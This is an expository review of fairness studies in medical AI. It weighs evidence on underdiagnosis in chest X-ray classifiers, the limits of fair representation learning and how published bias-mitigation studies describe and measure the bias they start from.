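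Reweighing removed the gap almost completely, as expected when labels are correct and a prevalence difference is the only problem. It also lowered overall accuracy from 88% to 84%, because the test images had the same 70% and 30% pattern. The result is therefore weak evidence of how reweighing would perform with mislabelled patients or with a disease that looks different in each group. Stanley and colleagues suggest that several sources of bias acting together could explain its failures on real data.

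Unlearning continues training until the network's internal features no longer predict the marker. A classifier could then identify the marked group no better than chance, but a 12-point gap in sensitivity remained. When there was no marker to unlearn, the method reduced accuracy from 85% to 79% and made results vary more between runs.

The separate models had a gap of over 20 points even without a marker. Stanley and colleagues attribute this to the different class balance in each group's training data. Training a separate model for each group effectively gives each model the patient's group, so it learns that group's prevalence. The study's main measure subtracts the gap found without a marker, and by that measure separate models seem to have solved the problem. On real data, which has no unmarked version for comparison, researchers could easily have mistaken the gap for an unknown bias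 in the images.

### When removing group information can work

Unlearning is one form of fair representation learning, which trains a model's internal representation of a patient to contain no information about the patient's group. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) proved that fair representation learning can't improve predictions if the test data have the same distribution as the training data.

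The proof uses two requirements, written in terms of mutual information I, which measures how much information one quantity contains about another. R_fair is the constrained representation, and R_standard is the one that standard training would produce.

- Effectiveness means removing group information that standard training would have kept, so in the training data I(A; R_standard) > I(A; R_fair) = 0.
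- Harmlessness means losing nothing useful for prediction, so in the test data I(Y; R_fair) = I(Y; X_Z, X_A).

An ideal standard model keeps group features only if they help to predict the label. Removing them can therefore be effective only if the training data are biased in the sense defined earlier, so that group features improve prediction beyond what the disease features allow. It is harmless only if group features give no such improvement in the test data. Training and test data with the same distribution can't meet both conditions. Most studies test on a random part of the dataset they train on, which may explain why benchmarks such as that of Zong and colleagues found no consistent benefit from bias mitigation methods.

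The proof assumes an ideal model with unlimited data. Jones and colleagues note that with little data, the constraint could still help by discouraging a model from learning irrelevant detail. They tested the method on the same eleven pairings of image dataset and patient characteristic that Jones and Glocker used. In every pairing, when neither the training nor the test data had added bias, the method matched standard training or did worse in both groups.

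They then altered the training data for one group by blurring half of its positive images, discarding half of its positive cases, or mislabelling half of its positive cases as negative. They left the test data unaltered. Fair representation learning clearly helped only with the blurred images, and only where a model could easily predict the group from the image. Where the group was hard to predict, the method substantially reduced accuracy for both groups, probably because removing the faint traces of group membership also removed signs of disease.

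These results fit poorly with *No Fair Lunch*, which recommends debiased representations for unfair prevalence disparities and suggests that unfair presentation disparities may have no general remedy. In the later experiments, the method helped little with prevalence disparities and clearly helped only with presentation disparities. However, blurring is a simple, artificial presentation disparity, and a model may find it easier to ignore than a disease that takes a different form in each group.

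Testing the method on real bias is even harder because it requires biased training data and unbiased test data from the same clinical problem, and researchers who had the unbiased data could simply train on them.

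## The dispute over underdiagnosis in chest X-ray models

The dispute began when *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reported that models that read chest X-rays classified sick patients as healthy more often if the patients were female, young, Black, Hispanic or insured by Medicaid. Critics mostly accepted that the measured rates differed, but not that the difference showed the models were biased. It is hard to interpret partly because the models were tested on data with the same faults as their training data.

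### The original study

The images came from three public collections. MIMIC-CXR, from a Boston hospital, has 371,858 images of 65,079 patients. CheXpert, from Stanford Hospital, has 223,648 images of 64,740 patients, and the NIH collection has 112,120 images of 30,805 patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained the same type of network on each collection and on all three combined, using only the images as input and repeating the training with five different random seeds. Race and insurance were available only for MIMIC-CXR, where about 68% of the images with a recorded race came from White patients and 19% from Black patients.

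Software had extracted the disease labels from radiologists' written reports. An image counts as "no finding" if none of its disease labels is positive. The study treats "no finding" as the condition to predict, which reverses the usual meaning of the measures. A false positive is now a patient with at least one finding whom the model calls healthy, so the false positive rate is an underdiagnosis rate:

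underdiagnosis rate in group s = Pr(model predicts "no finding" | group s, image has a finding)

The false negative rate for "no finding" is likewise an overdiagnosis rate. The researchers used one cut-off for all groups, chosen to maximise the F1 score.

According to the reanalysis by Lotfinia and colleagues, the underdiagnosis rate in MIMIC-CXR (the share of patients with a finding whom the model wrongly cleared) differed by up to 12.2 percentage points between four groups defined by race and sex. Women and younger patients had the highest rates in MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and the combined data, and patients who belonged to two under-served groups at once often had even higher rates. In the NIH data, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates. The NIH hospital selects its patients for research, and its test set had only 37 "no finding" images from patients over 80.

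Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also found that groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis. They reasoned that a model that was simply less accurate for a group would make more errors of both kinds, and concluded that the models were selectively underdiagnosing these groups. This pattern rules out random error, but using the same cut-off for every group also produces it whenever a model gives one group higher "no finding" scores, even if the model ranks patients equally well within each group.

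They also calculated how often patients whom the model cleared were actually sick. By this measure the bias tended to run the other way, favouring women over men and younger patients over older ones. They attributed this to prevalence, since far fewer of the youngest patients are sick. The two measures also conflict in the invented clinic at its 10% risk cut-off, where young patients with a finding are more likely to be missed, but young patients whom the model clears are more likely to be healthy.

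### The objection

In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued that the study's design could not establish algorithmic underdiagnosis. Their argument started from differences between the patient groups, which vary in size and age (population shift), in how common each disease is (prevalence shift), and possibly in how often doctors miss their diseases (annotation shift).

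Population and prevalence shift matter because all groups share one cut-off. In CheXpert, "no finding" applies to 7% of images of White women over 40 and 9% of images of Asian and Black women over 40. Among women under 40, the figures are 15% for White women, 14% for Asian women and 21% for Black women. Bernhardt and colleagues expected one cut-off to give different error rates to groups that differ this much, with sensitivity and the false positive rate rising or falling together, as in the original results. The highest underdiagnosis rates were mostly in young patients, for whom "no finding" is also most common.

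The clinic's formula can be used to estimate how large this effect could be. Suppose a calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.87 can tell older from younger patients and wrongly clears 20% of Black women over 40 who have a finding. "No finding" rises from 9% in this group to 21% in Black women under 40, so at the same cut-off the model would wrongly clear 41% of the younger women who have a finding. Age differences in prevalence are therefore large enough to produce a very wide gap. The race differences within each age band are smaller, so this calculation explains less of the gaps between races.

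Annotation shift is a more serious problem, because a model learns from labels that mean different things in different groups. According to Bernhardt and colleagues, resampling, reweighting or new cut-offs can correct for the other two shifts, but perhaps only relabelling the images can correct for this one. They thought researchers would be unable to choose a remedy if they called any increase in the rate "underdiagnosis" without identifying the cause.

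Their last premise is that any labelling errors in the training data were also in the test data, because Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had split each collection at random. An unfair model that had learned the doctors' errors might then show no gap, while a fair model might show one because it would correctly find disease in images that doctors had mislabelled as clear. To interpret the gap as underdiagnosis by the model, one has to assume that the test labels are correct. But then the training labels are correct too, so the model can't have learned underdiagnosis from them.

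This argument works well against the claim that the models copied and amplified doctors' errors, but it is weaker as an explanation of the results. When a fair model finds disease that the records say is absent, the study counts an overdiagnosis, but the under-served groups had fewer of these. The argument also leaves out unfairness from sources other than labels. A model could do worse for a group because it was trained on too few of those patients, although ranking performance should then differ as well.

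At least two explanations fit the observed pattern, and the records alone aren't enough to tell them apart. "No finding" may really be more common in some groups, or doctors may regularly record some recognisable form of disease as "no finding" in those groups, and the model may have learned to do the same. Either would make "no finding" more common in the records for those groups, so a calibrated model would give those groups higher "no finding" scores.

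Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) published a second critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, alongside this one. According to Lotfinia and colleagues, it argues that researchers must account for confounding factors before they attribute a difference to group membership. The original study had done this in one case, excluding patients on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65, from its main comparison because their results were so confounded by age. The same concern applies to race, since Black patients in these collections are on average several years younger than White patients.

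### The case for the original conclusion

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues published a reply in 2022. According to *Diagnosis*, a news item in *The Pathologist* (Lee, 2022), they agreed with several of the points, including prevalence shift, the difficulty of training on biased data and the use of software to assign the "no finding" label. They maintained that the datasets contain biases that researchers must address before anyone uses such models in clinics.

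The best argument for their position is already in the 2021 paper. They acknowledged there that disease prevalence differs between groups and that their measure doesn't directly involve it. They still considered equal underdiagnosis rates desirable, because a group that the model misses more often is at a disadvantage even if lower prevalence is the reason. In triage, the model would send a patient whose collapsed lung it missed to the back of the queue, even if its probabilities were well calibrated for people of the same age.

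In keeping with this view, they define bias as a difference in performance for or against a group, so a gap counts as bias whatever its cause. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether "bias" refers to what happens to patients or to a fault in the model. Bernhardt and colleagues anticipated the argument from harm and answered that biased data make it difficult even to establish whether a model is biased. They also said that they weren't suggesting the models were fair.

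The argument from harm is a convincing reason not to deploy a model with such a gap, provided that the labels are accurate enough to show that the gap is real. It is much less helpful for deciding what to do next. If the cause is a shift in scores, a separate cut-off for each group could equalise the underdiagnosis rates, but the groups with more underdiagnosis would then get more false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues objected to separate cut-offs because they are imprecise for small groups, the number of cut-offs needed grows exponentially with the number of patient characteristics, and self-reported race is inconsistent. Equalising both error rates might also require deliberately worsening predictions for some groups.

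Researchers kept using the measure after the critique. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) applied it to a model trained on images and text. In MIMIC images, the underdiagnosis rate differed by about 20 points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40, and underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis again moved in opposite directions. The same objection applies, since these age groups probably differ greatly in how often their X-rays are clear.

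### Resampling the test patients

The three critics and a colleague then tested part of the objection in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023). They trained similar networks on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR and looked at two labels, "no finding" and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). They set each cut-off to give an overall false positive rate of 20%, then resampled the test images so that White, Asian and Black patients were equally represented and had similar ages and disease prevalence. The table gives the results for White and Black patients.

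| Label and dataset | False positive rate, original: White / Black | After resampling | Sensitivity, original: White / Black | After resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding, CheXpert | 20% / 23% | 20% / 20% | 79% / 84% | 80% / 81% |
| No finding, MIMIC-CXR | 19% / 25% | 20% / 21% | 75% / 80% | 74% / 77% |
| Effusion, CheXpert | 21% / 16% | 21% / 18% | 77% / 71% | 78% / 72% |
| Effusion, MIMIC-CXR | 22% / 15% | 22% / 16% | 84% / 79% | 85% / 80% |

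After resampling, most of the gap disappeared for "no finding", but most of it remained for effusion, with Black patients getting fewer false alarms and more missed effusions. AUROC was similar across race groups before and after resampling.

Glocker and colleagues describe the resampling as a correction for population and prevalence shift, but changing the ratio of "no finding" images to others can't by itself change either error rate. Resampling can change the mix of patients within each of these two kinds of image. Age and type of disease are obvious candidates. Among MIMIC-CXR test images with a finding, 38% of White patients' images showed an effusion, compared with 26% of Black patients'. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had found that the sick patients their models missed were less likely than other sick patients to have an effusion and more likely to have a lung lesion. If Black patients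 more often have findings that are hard to see, a model will miss disease in them more often even if it makes no use of race.

A comparison of models trained on different datasets supports this explanation. "No finding" applied to 29% of White patients' images and 40% of Black patients' images in the MIMIC-CXR training data, compared with 8% and 10% in CheXpert. If the models had simply learned each group's prevalence, the clinic's formula gives a gap in false positive rates on MIMIC-CXR test images of about 10 points for the model trained on MIMIC-CXR and about 4 points for the one trained on CheXpert. The gap was 6 points for both, so Glocker and colleagues inferred that the composition of the test set was a more likely cause than the model.

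However, another of their experiments shows that a model's access to information about race can also matter. They trained a version of the network to predict race and sex as well as disease. On MIMIC-CXR effusions, the gap between White and Black patients widened from 7 to 12 points in false positive rate and from 5 to 12 points in sensitivity. For a calibrated model with access to each patient's race, the formula predicts a false positive rate of 13% and a sensitivity of 76% for Black patients. The observed values were 11% and 74%.

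Ordinary disease models may hold the same information without using it. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) froze the internal features of disease models, trained a new output layer on them to predict age, race or sex, and found significant information about all three. The study links this encoding to gaps between groups. Glocker and colleagues argue that such a test can't show that a model uses the information, because the new output layer may weight the features quite differently from the one that predicts disease. They consider successful prediction of race necessary but not sufficient to show that the model uses race.

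### View, breast tissue and label errors

How the X-ray was taken also explains part of the gap. Hospitals often X-ray very ill patients in bed, from front to back, and others standing, from back to front. Lotfinia and colleagues reanalysed figures from a 2024 study by Lotter, which used separate cut-offs for the two views in MIMIC-CXR. The largest difference in sensitivity between race groups fell from 7.7 points to 4.2. These cut-offs do not depend on race, so they avoid several objections to group-specific cut-offs.

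Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, tested the idea that models do worse for women because breast tissue leaves the lungs underexposed. They trained models on images from the NIH and CheXpert collections, using training sets with no women, half women or only women. They measured performance by AUROC, so a shared cut-off couldn't cause any gap between the sexes. For pneumothorax in the NIH data, the models did better for men even when all the training images showed women. For the same disease in CheXpert, the models did better for women. Cropping out the lower two fifths of each image, which removes the breasts, slightly reduced performance for both sexes and didn't close the gap.

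Weng and colleagues also tested each collection's pneumothorax models on the other collection. Large gaps between men and women appeared only on NIH test images, whichever collection the model had trained on. A fixed anatomical difference should produce a similar gap in both collections, so these results count against the breast-tissue explanation. They suggest that the cause is something particular to the NIH patients or labels, but Weng and colleagues could not identify it.

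Label errors are a plausible cause. Some patients have dozens of images, and the NIH collection has 184 of one patient. When a follow-up report says nothing has changed, the labelling software can record "no finding" even if the patient is still ill. Weng and colleagues therefore used one image per patient and, where possible, chose one with a disease label. Performance was considerably better than with a randomly chosen image, especially in the NIH data. They interpret this as strong evidence of errors in the "no finding" label.

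Other evidence suggests that the labels are poor. Bernhardt and colleagues cite a comparison with radiologists in which the CheXpert software had an F1 score of only 0.76 for "no finding". In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) had two board-certified radiologists review a subset of the labels in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert and found substantial disagreement. In one example, the report contains nothing to suggest pneumonia, but the software recorded pneumonia because the word appears in the text.

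When a healthy patient has a false disease label, a model that correctly clears the patient appears to underdiagnose. But if such errors are equally common in every group, they create only a small gap between groups. Suppose 29% of White patients' images and 38% of Black patients' images are truly clear, and the software records a false finding on 10% of the clear images in both groups. If a model otherwise treats the groups identically and has roughly the error rates in the table, the measured gap would be about one percentage point. To explain a gap of 12 points, label errors would have to be much more common in some groups than in others, or of a kind that models learn to copy.

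### Two hospitals and 117 models

Most of these studies tested one or two types of network. Lotfinia and colleagues asked whether the pattern of similar ranking performance with different operating points holds more generally. They used nine publicly available image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. For each of 13 chest X-ray findings, they fitted a logistic regression to each encoder's output, producing 117 models. Each model used one cut-off for all patients, set to give 80% sensitivity on validation data. The measures again have their usual meanings, so a false positive is a false alarm.

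The group difference was the highest value in any race group minus the lowest. Such a difference is almost always above zero, even if a model treats all groups equally, so Lotfinia and colleagues estimated how large it would be by chance.

| Race differences in 117 models | Hospitals pooled | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant AUROC difference | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Median AUROC difference (expected by chance) | 0.059 (0.035) | 0.060 (0.046) | 0.034 (0.033) |
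| Models with a significant difference in false positive rate | 117 | 107 | 54 |
| Median difference in false positive rate, points (expected by chance) | 21.0 (3.0) | 11.8 (3.8) | 5.9 (2.9) |

Within each hospital, the race groups often differed significantly in false positive rates but never in ranking performance. Groups with lower false positive rates also tended to have lower sensitivity. In MIMIC-CXR, the Hispanic group had the lowest false positive rate in 89 models and the lowest sensitivity in 61. In CheXpert, which had too few Hispanic patients to compare, the Black group had the lowest false positive rate in 68 models and the lowest sensitivity in 69. This agrees with the original study's finding that models miss more disease in Black and Hispanic patients, though no race difference in sensitivity was statistically significant in either hospital.

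Pooling the hospitals nearly doubled the median difference in false positive rates compared with MIMIC-CXR alone. All the Hispanic test patients came from MIMIC-CXR and 77% of the Asian patients came from CheXpert, so a comparison between these groups is largely a comparison between hospitals. Models can easily learn to recognize the hospital. Rafferty and Rajan trained one that identified which of four collections an image came from with almost perfect accuracy.

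Lotfinia and colleagues give the same explanation for the 40 AUROC differences that became significant after pooling. That explanation may be right, but the median AUROC difference was no larger in the pooled data than in MIMIC-CXR, and the difference expected by chance was smaller because there were more patients. Some of the 40 may therefore be real differences that MIMIC-CXR alone was too small to confirm.

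Age and the X-ray view explained only part of the differences in false positive rates. Among patients matched by hospital, view and age band, the average race difference was still significant in 88 of the 117 models. Within hospitals, AUROC differed significantly by insurance type in 59 models, but in none after patients were also matched by age band. This supports the concern about confounding, at least for insurance. AUROC also differed significantly by age in 64 models, so shared cut-offs don't fully explain the gaps between younger and older patients.

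The results for sex were nearly the same as those for race. AUROC differed significantly between women and men in only one of five collections, the Spanish PadChest. Eight models showed a difference there, and seven of them were models for detecting an enlarged heart that ranked women's images better. Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant sex difference in AUROC in the NIH data, where Weng and colleagues had seen large gaps for pneumothorax. The two teams sampled patients and trained models differently, and Lotfinia and colleagues' NIH test set had fewer than 2,800 patients, so their analysis could have missed a real gap.

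The choice of encoder had little effect. Lotfinia and colleagues pretrained 22 more encoders themselves, some on race-balanced data or on reports with all mentions of race, sex and age removed. The median race difference in false positive rates within hospitals was 9.6 points after race-balanced pretraining and 8.9 points after pretraining on the natural data. Even an untrained encoder with random weights gave a difference of 9.3 points. The difference can therefore arise without a sophisticated internal representation of race. However, the final logistic regression was always trained on the original mix of patients, so these results don't show the effect of balancing the whole training process.

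### Resampling patients instead of counting images

Many patients in these collections have several X-rays, and a model that raises a false alarm on one will often do so on the next. Treating every image as independent therefore overestimates how much information the data contain. To avoid this, Lotfinia and colleagues randomly resampled patients with replacement 1,000 times, keeping all of each patient's images together. For each sample, they measured how far each group's result differed from its value in the full test set. The spread of these differences shows what group differences to expect by chance.

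To check the method, they shuffled the recorded race among patients, so that any difference between the groups was due to chance. A sound test at the 5% level should then give a significant result about 5% of the time.

| Measure, with race shuffled | False findings when counting images | False findings when resampling patients |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 13% | 6% |
| Sensitivity | 21% | 7% |
| False positive rate | 52% | 5% |

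Counting images would produce a "significant" difference in false positive rates about half the time when there is no real difference. Studies of chest X-ray models that report narrow confidence intervals based on image counts may have the same problem.

Lotfinia and colleagues used these results to reassess nine published studies that had enough detail, covering six types of medical image. Only one of 34 AUROC differences between patient groups was significant, and none was under a more cautious test. Of 49 differences in sensitivity or false positive rate, 36 were significant. The 12.2-point gap that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported remained significant after an adjustment for repeated images, which put the difference expected by chance at 3.6 points. The larger gap in MIMIC-CXR also remained significant, but the 3-point gap for "no finding" that Glocker and colleagues saw in CheXpert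 did not. Because the CheXpert gap may have been due to chance, its disappearance after resampling is weak evidence about causes.

### What the AUROC tests could have missed

Lotfinia and colleagues stress that a non-significant difference in AUROC doesn't mean the groups are equal. In MIMIC-CXR, the difference for a typical model had to be about 0.082 to reach significance, even before correction for testing many models. The median observed difference was 0.060, somewhat more than chance would produce. Holding hospital, view and age fixed raised the threshold to 0.143, so only a very large difference would have been significant.

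They also measured how often the test detects a real difference. They shuffled race among patients, then added random noise to the scores of the smallest race group. The result was significant only 25% of the time when the noise produced a median AUROC difference of 0.042, and 64% of the time when more noise produced a median difference of 0.078. False positive rates are easier to compare because most images lack any given finding, so each group has many negative images. The contrast between 107 significant differences and none may therefore partly reflect how much data was available for each measure. The study is good evidence that operating points differ by race within a hospital, but much weaker evidence that ranking performance does not differ.

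It also doesn't identify why the operating points differ. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the median false positive rate was 13% for Hispanic patients and 28% for White patients, with sensitivities of 50% and 70%, respectively. The clinic's formula gives almost exactly these figures for two groups with equal ranking performance and shifted scores. Prevalence alone could cause the shift in a calibrated model that recognises the groups if the odds of a typical finding were about 1.8 times as high in young White patients as in young Hispanic patients, for example a prevalence of 10% against 6%. That is plausible in a hospital population, but Lotfinia and colleagues didn't test it. The same shift could occur if doctors recorded fewer of the Hispanic patients' findings, in which case the true number of missed findings would be higher than the study could measure.

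## What published mitigation studies report about the bias they start from

Researchers could debate the chest X-ray models in detail because several teams had access to the same public datasets. For most mitigation studies, readers have only the published description of the initial bias. To find out whether these descriptions usually stop at patient counts, someone would have to sample mitigation studies and record what each one reports about the sources of that bias. None of the four healthcare reviews discussed below did this. The reviewers recorded information such as patient groups, techniques and results, so the evidence that the descriptions lack detail is indirect.

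### Reviews of mitigation studies

Three of the reviews cover attempts to reduce bias. *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (2022) is limited to racial bias. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviews models built from health records. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (2026) covers all kinds of clinical data but deals mostly with racial and ethnic bias.

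| Review | Studies included | Search ended | Mitigation studies reporting success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias* | 12 | September 2021 | 8 of 8 |
| Chen and colleagues | 20 | December 2023 | 12 of 15 |
| *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias* | 35 | November 2022 | 30 of 35 |

These totals can't be added, because six of the eight mitigation studies in the 2022 review also appear in the 2026 one. The 2022 review counts two of those six as successes, but the 2026 review lists one of the two as ineffective and the other as having no observable effect.

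These reviews count a technique as successful if the original researchers did. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* found no shared definition or threshold for success among its 35 studies, and no study whose researchers had asked patients or clinicians what reduction in bias would be meaningful. By the researchers' own definitions, every technique that changed the training data or the training process succeeded. The reviewers suspect publication bias, but rebalancing and threshold changes could also produce a high success rate. Benchmarks that compare techniques with tuned standard training have found far less benefit.

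The 2026 review also groups studies by "type of bias", but the types are race and ethnicity (28 studies), gender (8), age (6) and a few others. These types identify the patients affected but not the source of the bias, so two studies of racial bias could be grouped together even if one starts from missed diagnoses and the other from a difference in prevalence.

Two of the 12 studies in the 2022 review assessed a mitigation technique without comparing it with a baseline model. One used reweighting to predict deaths in intensive care and, according to Chen and colleagues, reduced racial bias compared with existing mortality scores. That comparison changes both the model and the weights, so it can't isolate the effect of the weights. The other study predicted healthcare costs and seems to have had a baseline after all, because the review reports that a fairness measure improved from 0.12 to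 0.06.

Many of the successes that Chen and colleagues counted may have little to do with patient groups. Their table lists a fairness metric for only four of the 12 successful studies. The other eight used general measures such as AUROC or accuracy, and the table usually doesn't show whether the researchers compared these between groups. Some studies only corrected class imbalance. One resampled patients because few returned to hospital, and another created synthetic records to balance the health categories of Indonesian pilgrims.

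The same table summarises the problem that each of the 15 mitigation studies set out to solve, which is the closest any of these reviews comes to recording initial bias. Four studies started from imbalanced or sparse data, five from a difference between groups in predictions or errors, four from a more specific fault, such as missing values or differences between hospitals, and two from general concerns about the data. None of the four studies that started from a specific fault is listed as comparing demographic groups. The seven studies that concern such groups mostly started from a difference in predictions or errors, although one of them, on flu complications, went on to correct a specific distortion in the data on unvaccinated patients. These one-line summaries are weak evidence, since the papers may contain much more.

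One of the seven studies tested group imbalance and prevalence separately, in models that predict cardiovascular disease from the records of 109,490 patients in Tennessee. Resampling by group size did not significantly reduce bias, but resampling by the proportion of patients with the disease reduced the sensitivity gap between men and women, often with a slight loss of accuracy. This pattern is expected if the gap comes from a difference in prevalence.

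Some researchers clearly go beyond counts. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined an algorithm that predicted patients' future healthcare costs and found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. They changed the outcome that the algorithm predicted, which treats the fault as a problem with the label. The reviews disagree about this study and one other.

A reported gain is harder to interpret when a study describes the initial bias in little detail. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023), in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems*, surveyed 33 techniques tested mostly on census, credit and criminal justice data. They warn that the initial bias in the training and test data can greatly affect how well a technique appears to work. Their example is a fairness-aware decision tree that was more accurate than an ordinary one when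 the training data were biased and the test data were not. This fits the proof by Jones and colleagues that removing group information can't improve predictions if the training and test data have the same distribution.

### What prediction papers discuss

The fourth review has more detail on the faults that researchers discuss, but it covers prediction papers, not mitigation papers. In *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction*, Bleuze, Fort and colleagues (2026) examined 201 papers from 2019 to 2024, most of which used social media posts to predict depression. They recorded every statement about bias, whether it was a warning or a claim to have solved the problem.

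| Topic | Papers that mention it (of 201) |
|---|---|
| Class imbalance | 60 |
| People in the data differ from the target population | 52 |
| Whether the label is a valid sign of the condition | 38 |
| Small dataset | 22 |
| Annotation bias | 8 |
| Fairness between groups | 5 |
| Pre-existing bias in the data | 3 |

Class imbalance is the most commonly reported bias, and researchers typically treated it with resampling or weights to protect the model's performance. In 38 papers, researchers questioned their own labels, so the field considers more than class counts. "Pre-existing bias" is a narrow category, with examples such as a doctor's prejudice affecting a medical note, and its count of three papers excludes those in which researchers doubted their labels for other reasons. Mitigation papers might well discuss label faults more often, since bias is their subject.

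### FAIR-CARE and its sorting of datasets

In *FAIR-CARE*, Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi (2026) describe their starting data more systematically than most. They tested 12 mitigation techniques with six kinds of model on seven health datasets, more combinations than all but a few clinical studies cover. Some datasets allow comparisons by more than one patient characteristic, such as age and sex, so there were 11 pairs of dataset and characteristic, and 792 experiments in total. For each experiment they measured 11 fairness metrics before and after mitigation, and they published their code.

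The 11 pairs are sorted by how many of four shares are balanced, meaning between 0.4 and 0.6. The shares are the proportion of patients with the condition, the proportion in the disadvantaged group, and two figures labelled as joint probabilities of group and outcome. Five pairs have no balanced share and are called "skewed". Another five have one balanced share, the proportion in the disadvantaged group, and the remaining pair has two.

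The figures labelled as joint probabilities can't be joint. In a dataset on diabetes in women, 33% of the patients have diabetes, but the table gives a probability of 0.43 that a patient both has diabetes and belongs to the older group. The 0.43 makes sense as the diabetes rate among older women. The table implies a rate of 15% among younger women, and weighting the two rates by group size gives the overall 33%. Interpreting the other figures the same way also gives the overall rate for every pair except the one from US diabetes patients, where the stated 57% seems to be the share without the outcome.

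On this reading, the last two shares show whether about half of each group has the condition, not whether the groups differ in prevalence. In the stroke data, about 5% of both urban and rural patients had a stroke, so prevalence does not differ, but the table still marks these shares as skewed. The sorting therefore counts class imbalance more than once and leaves out prevalence differences.

Prevalence differences nevertheless correspond to the categories. The next table gives the prevalence in each group and how many of 11 fairness metrics the six kinds of model satisfied, on average, before mitigation. The group that Criscuolo and colleagues define as disadvantaged is listed second.

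| Dataset and comparison | Category | Prevalence | Ratio, higher to lower | Metrics satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, older / younger | Skewed | 7% / 2% | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Diabetes in women, older / younger | Skewed | 43% / 15% | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| Heart attack, men / women | Skewed | 6% / 12% | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| AIDS, White / non-White | Skewed | 25% / 19% | 1.3 | 8.3 |
| AIDS, not homosexual / homosexual | Skewed | 21% / 24% | 1.1 | 8.2 |
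| AIDS, older / younger | Balanced once | 24% / 22% | 1.1 | 9.5 |
| Alzheimer's, men / women | Balanced once | 36% / 34% | 1.1 | 8.2 |
| Alzheimer's, White / non-White | Balanced once | 36% / 34% | 1.1 | 8.8 |
| Stroke, urban / rural | Balanced once | 5% / 5% | 1.0 | 8.5 |
| Sepsis, men / women | Balanced once | 4% / 4% | 1.0 | 6.2 |

Criscuolo and colleagues observe that skewed datasets generally satisfy fewer metrics. The ratio of prevalences fits the results better than the label "skewed" or "balanced" does. The three pairs with a ratio of 2 or more satisfy the fewest metrics, while the other two skewed pairs do about as well as the balanced ones. The exception is sepsis by sex, but only about 14 women in that dataset died, so chance could easily produce a gap. A stricter count, which also requires results to be stable across test folds, shows the same pattern less clearly.

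The choice of metrics helps explain this. Eight of the 11 depend directly on prevalence, so they generally differ between groups with different prevalence even when sensitivity and the false positive rate are equal. One is the share of a group's patients whose disease the model misses, which equals prevalence × (1 − sensitivity). These counts compare groups by ratio, and a metric passes if one group's value is no more than about 1.35 times the other's. Even with equal sensitivity, the three pairs at the top of the table would have to fail the missed-disease metric. But ten pairs from six datasets are too few to establish the cause, because the datasets also differ in size, disease and inputs.

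The one pair that is balanced in both respects satisfied nearly all the metrics with every model, and Criscuolo and colleagues infer that balanced data can lead to optimal fairness. This pair concerns hospital readmission among US diabetes patients, with readmission rates of 43% and 41% in the two groups. The most accurate model was right 62% of the time, compared with about 57% for always predicting the more common outcome. A model that predicts this poorly can easily make similar errors in both groups.

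Changes to the data also affect how techniques compare. Optimised pre-processing, which edits inputs and labels, ranked first for fairness among the techniques that alter data. On the heart attack data it raised the number of satisfied metrics to nine, but sensitivity fell from 96% to 36%. A technique that learns a "fair" representation of each patient ranked first for accuracy, precision and sensitivity. Its early results were very poor, so the researchers switched to a balanced subset of about 1,000 patients and tuned its settings. Precision rises with prevalence, so if the test patients came from the same subset, class balance could explain part of its lead.

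The researchers also removed patients with missing values and outliers, partly to prevent bias. This and other cleaning cut the stroke data from 5,110 patients to 2,882. If records are incomplete more often in one group, or among sicker patients, removing them creates a selection effect that readers can't detect from the remaining counts.

### A lung-screening study that states its assumptions

Conahan, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Easy ensemble classifier-group and intersectional fairness and threshold (EEC-GIFT)*, are unusual in stating what they assume about the initial bias. They developed models to decide which smokers should have lung cancer screening, and used reweighing and a choice of cut-off to equalise sensitivity between Black and White smokers. They assumed that lung cancer was equally common in both groups, that the participants represented the real population, and that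 data collection was unbiased.

Their figure describing the 33,403 people in the training data shows the three counts. Lung cancer occurred in 4.12% of these people, and 5.74% were Black. The cancer rate was 4.44% for Black smokers and 4.10% for White smokers. The researchers tested the first assumption and found no significant difference between these two rates (P = 0.47). But with only about 1,900 Black smokers, the difference would have to reach about 0.9 percentage points to be significant, so the test could miss a cancer rate that was a fifth higher among Black smokers. The researchers acknowledge that other studies have found significant racial differences in lung cancer incidence among smokers.

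If the rates really are equal, reweighing has nothing to correct. The published rates give a weight of 0.93 for Black smokers with cancer and almost exactly 1 for everyone else. Logistic regression also had no clear sensitivity gap to close. In the training phase, at the chosen type of cut-off, its average gap was 2.4 points before reweighing (95% interval −5.0 to 9.3) and −1.4 points after (−10.5 to 6.8).

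Conahan and colleagues do not report testing their second assumption, and they contradict it when they attribute the lower sensitivity for White smokers to "biases in the PLCO data collection". PLCO is the screening trial that supplied the data.

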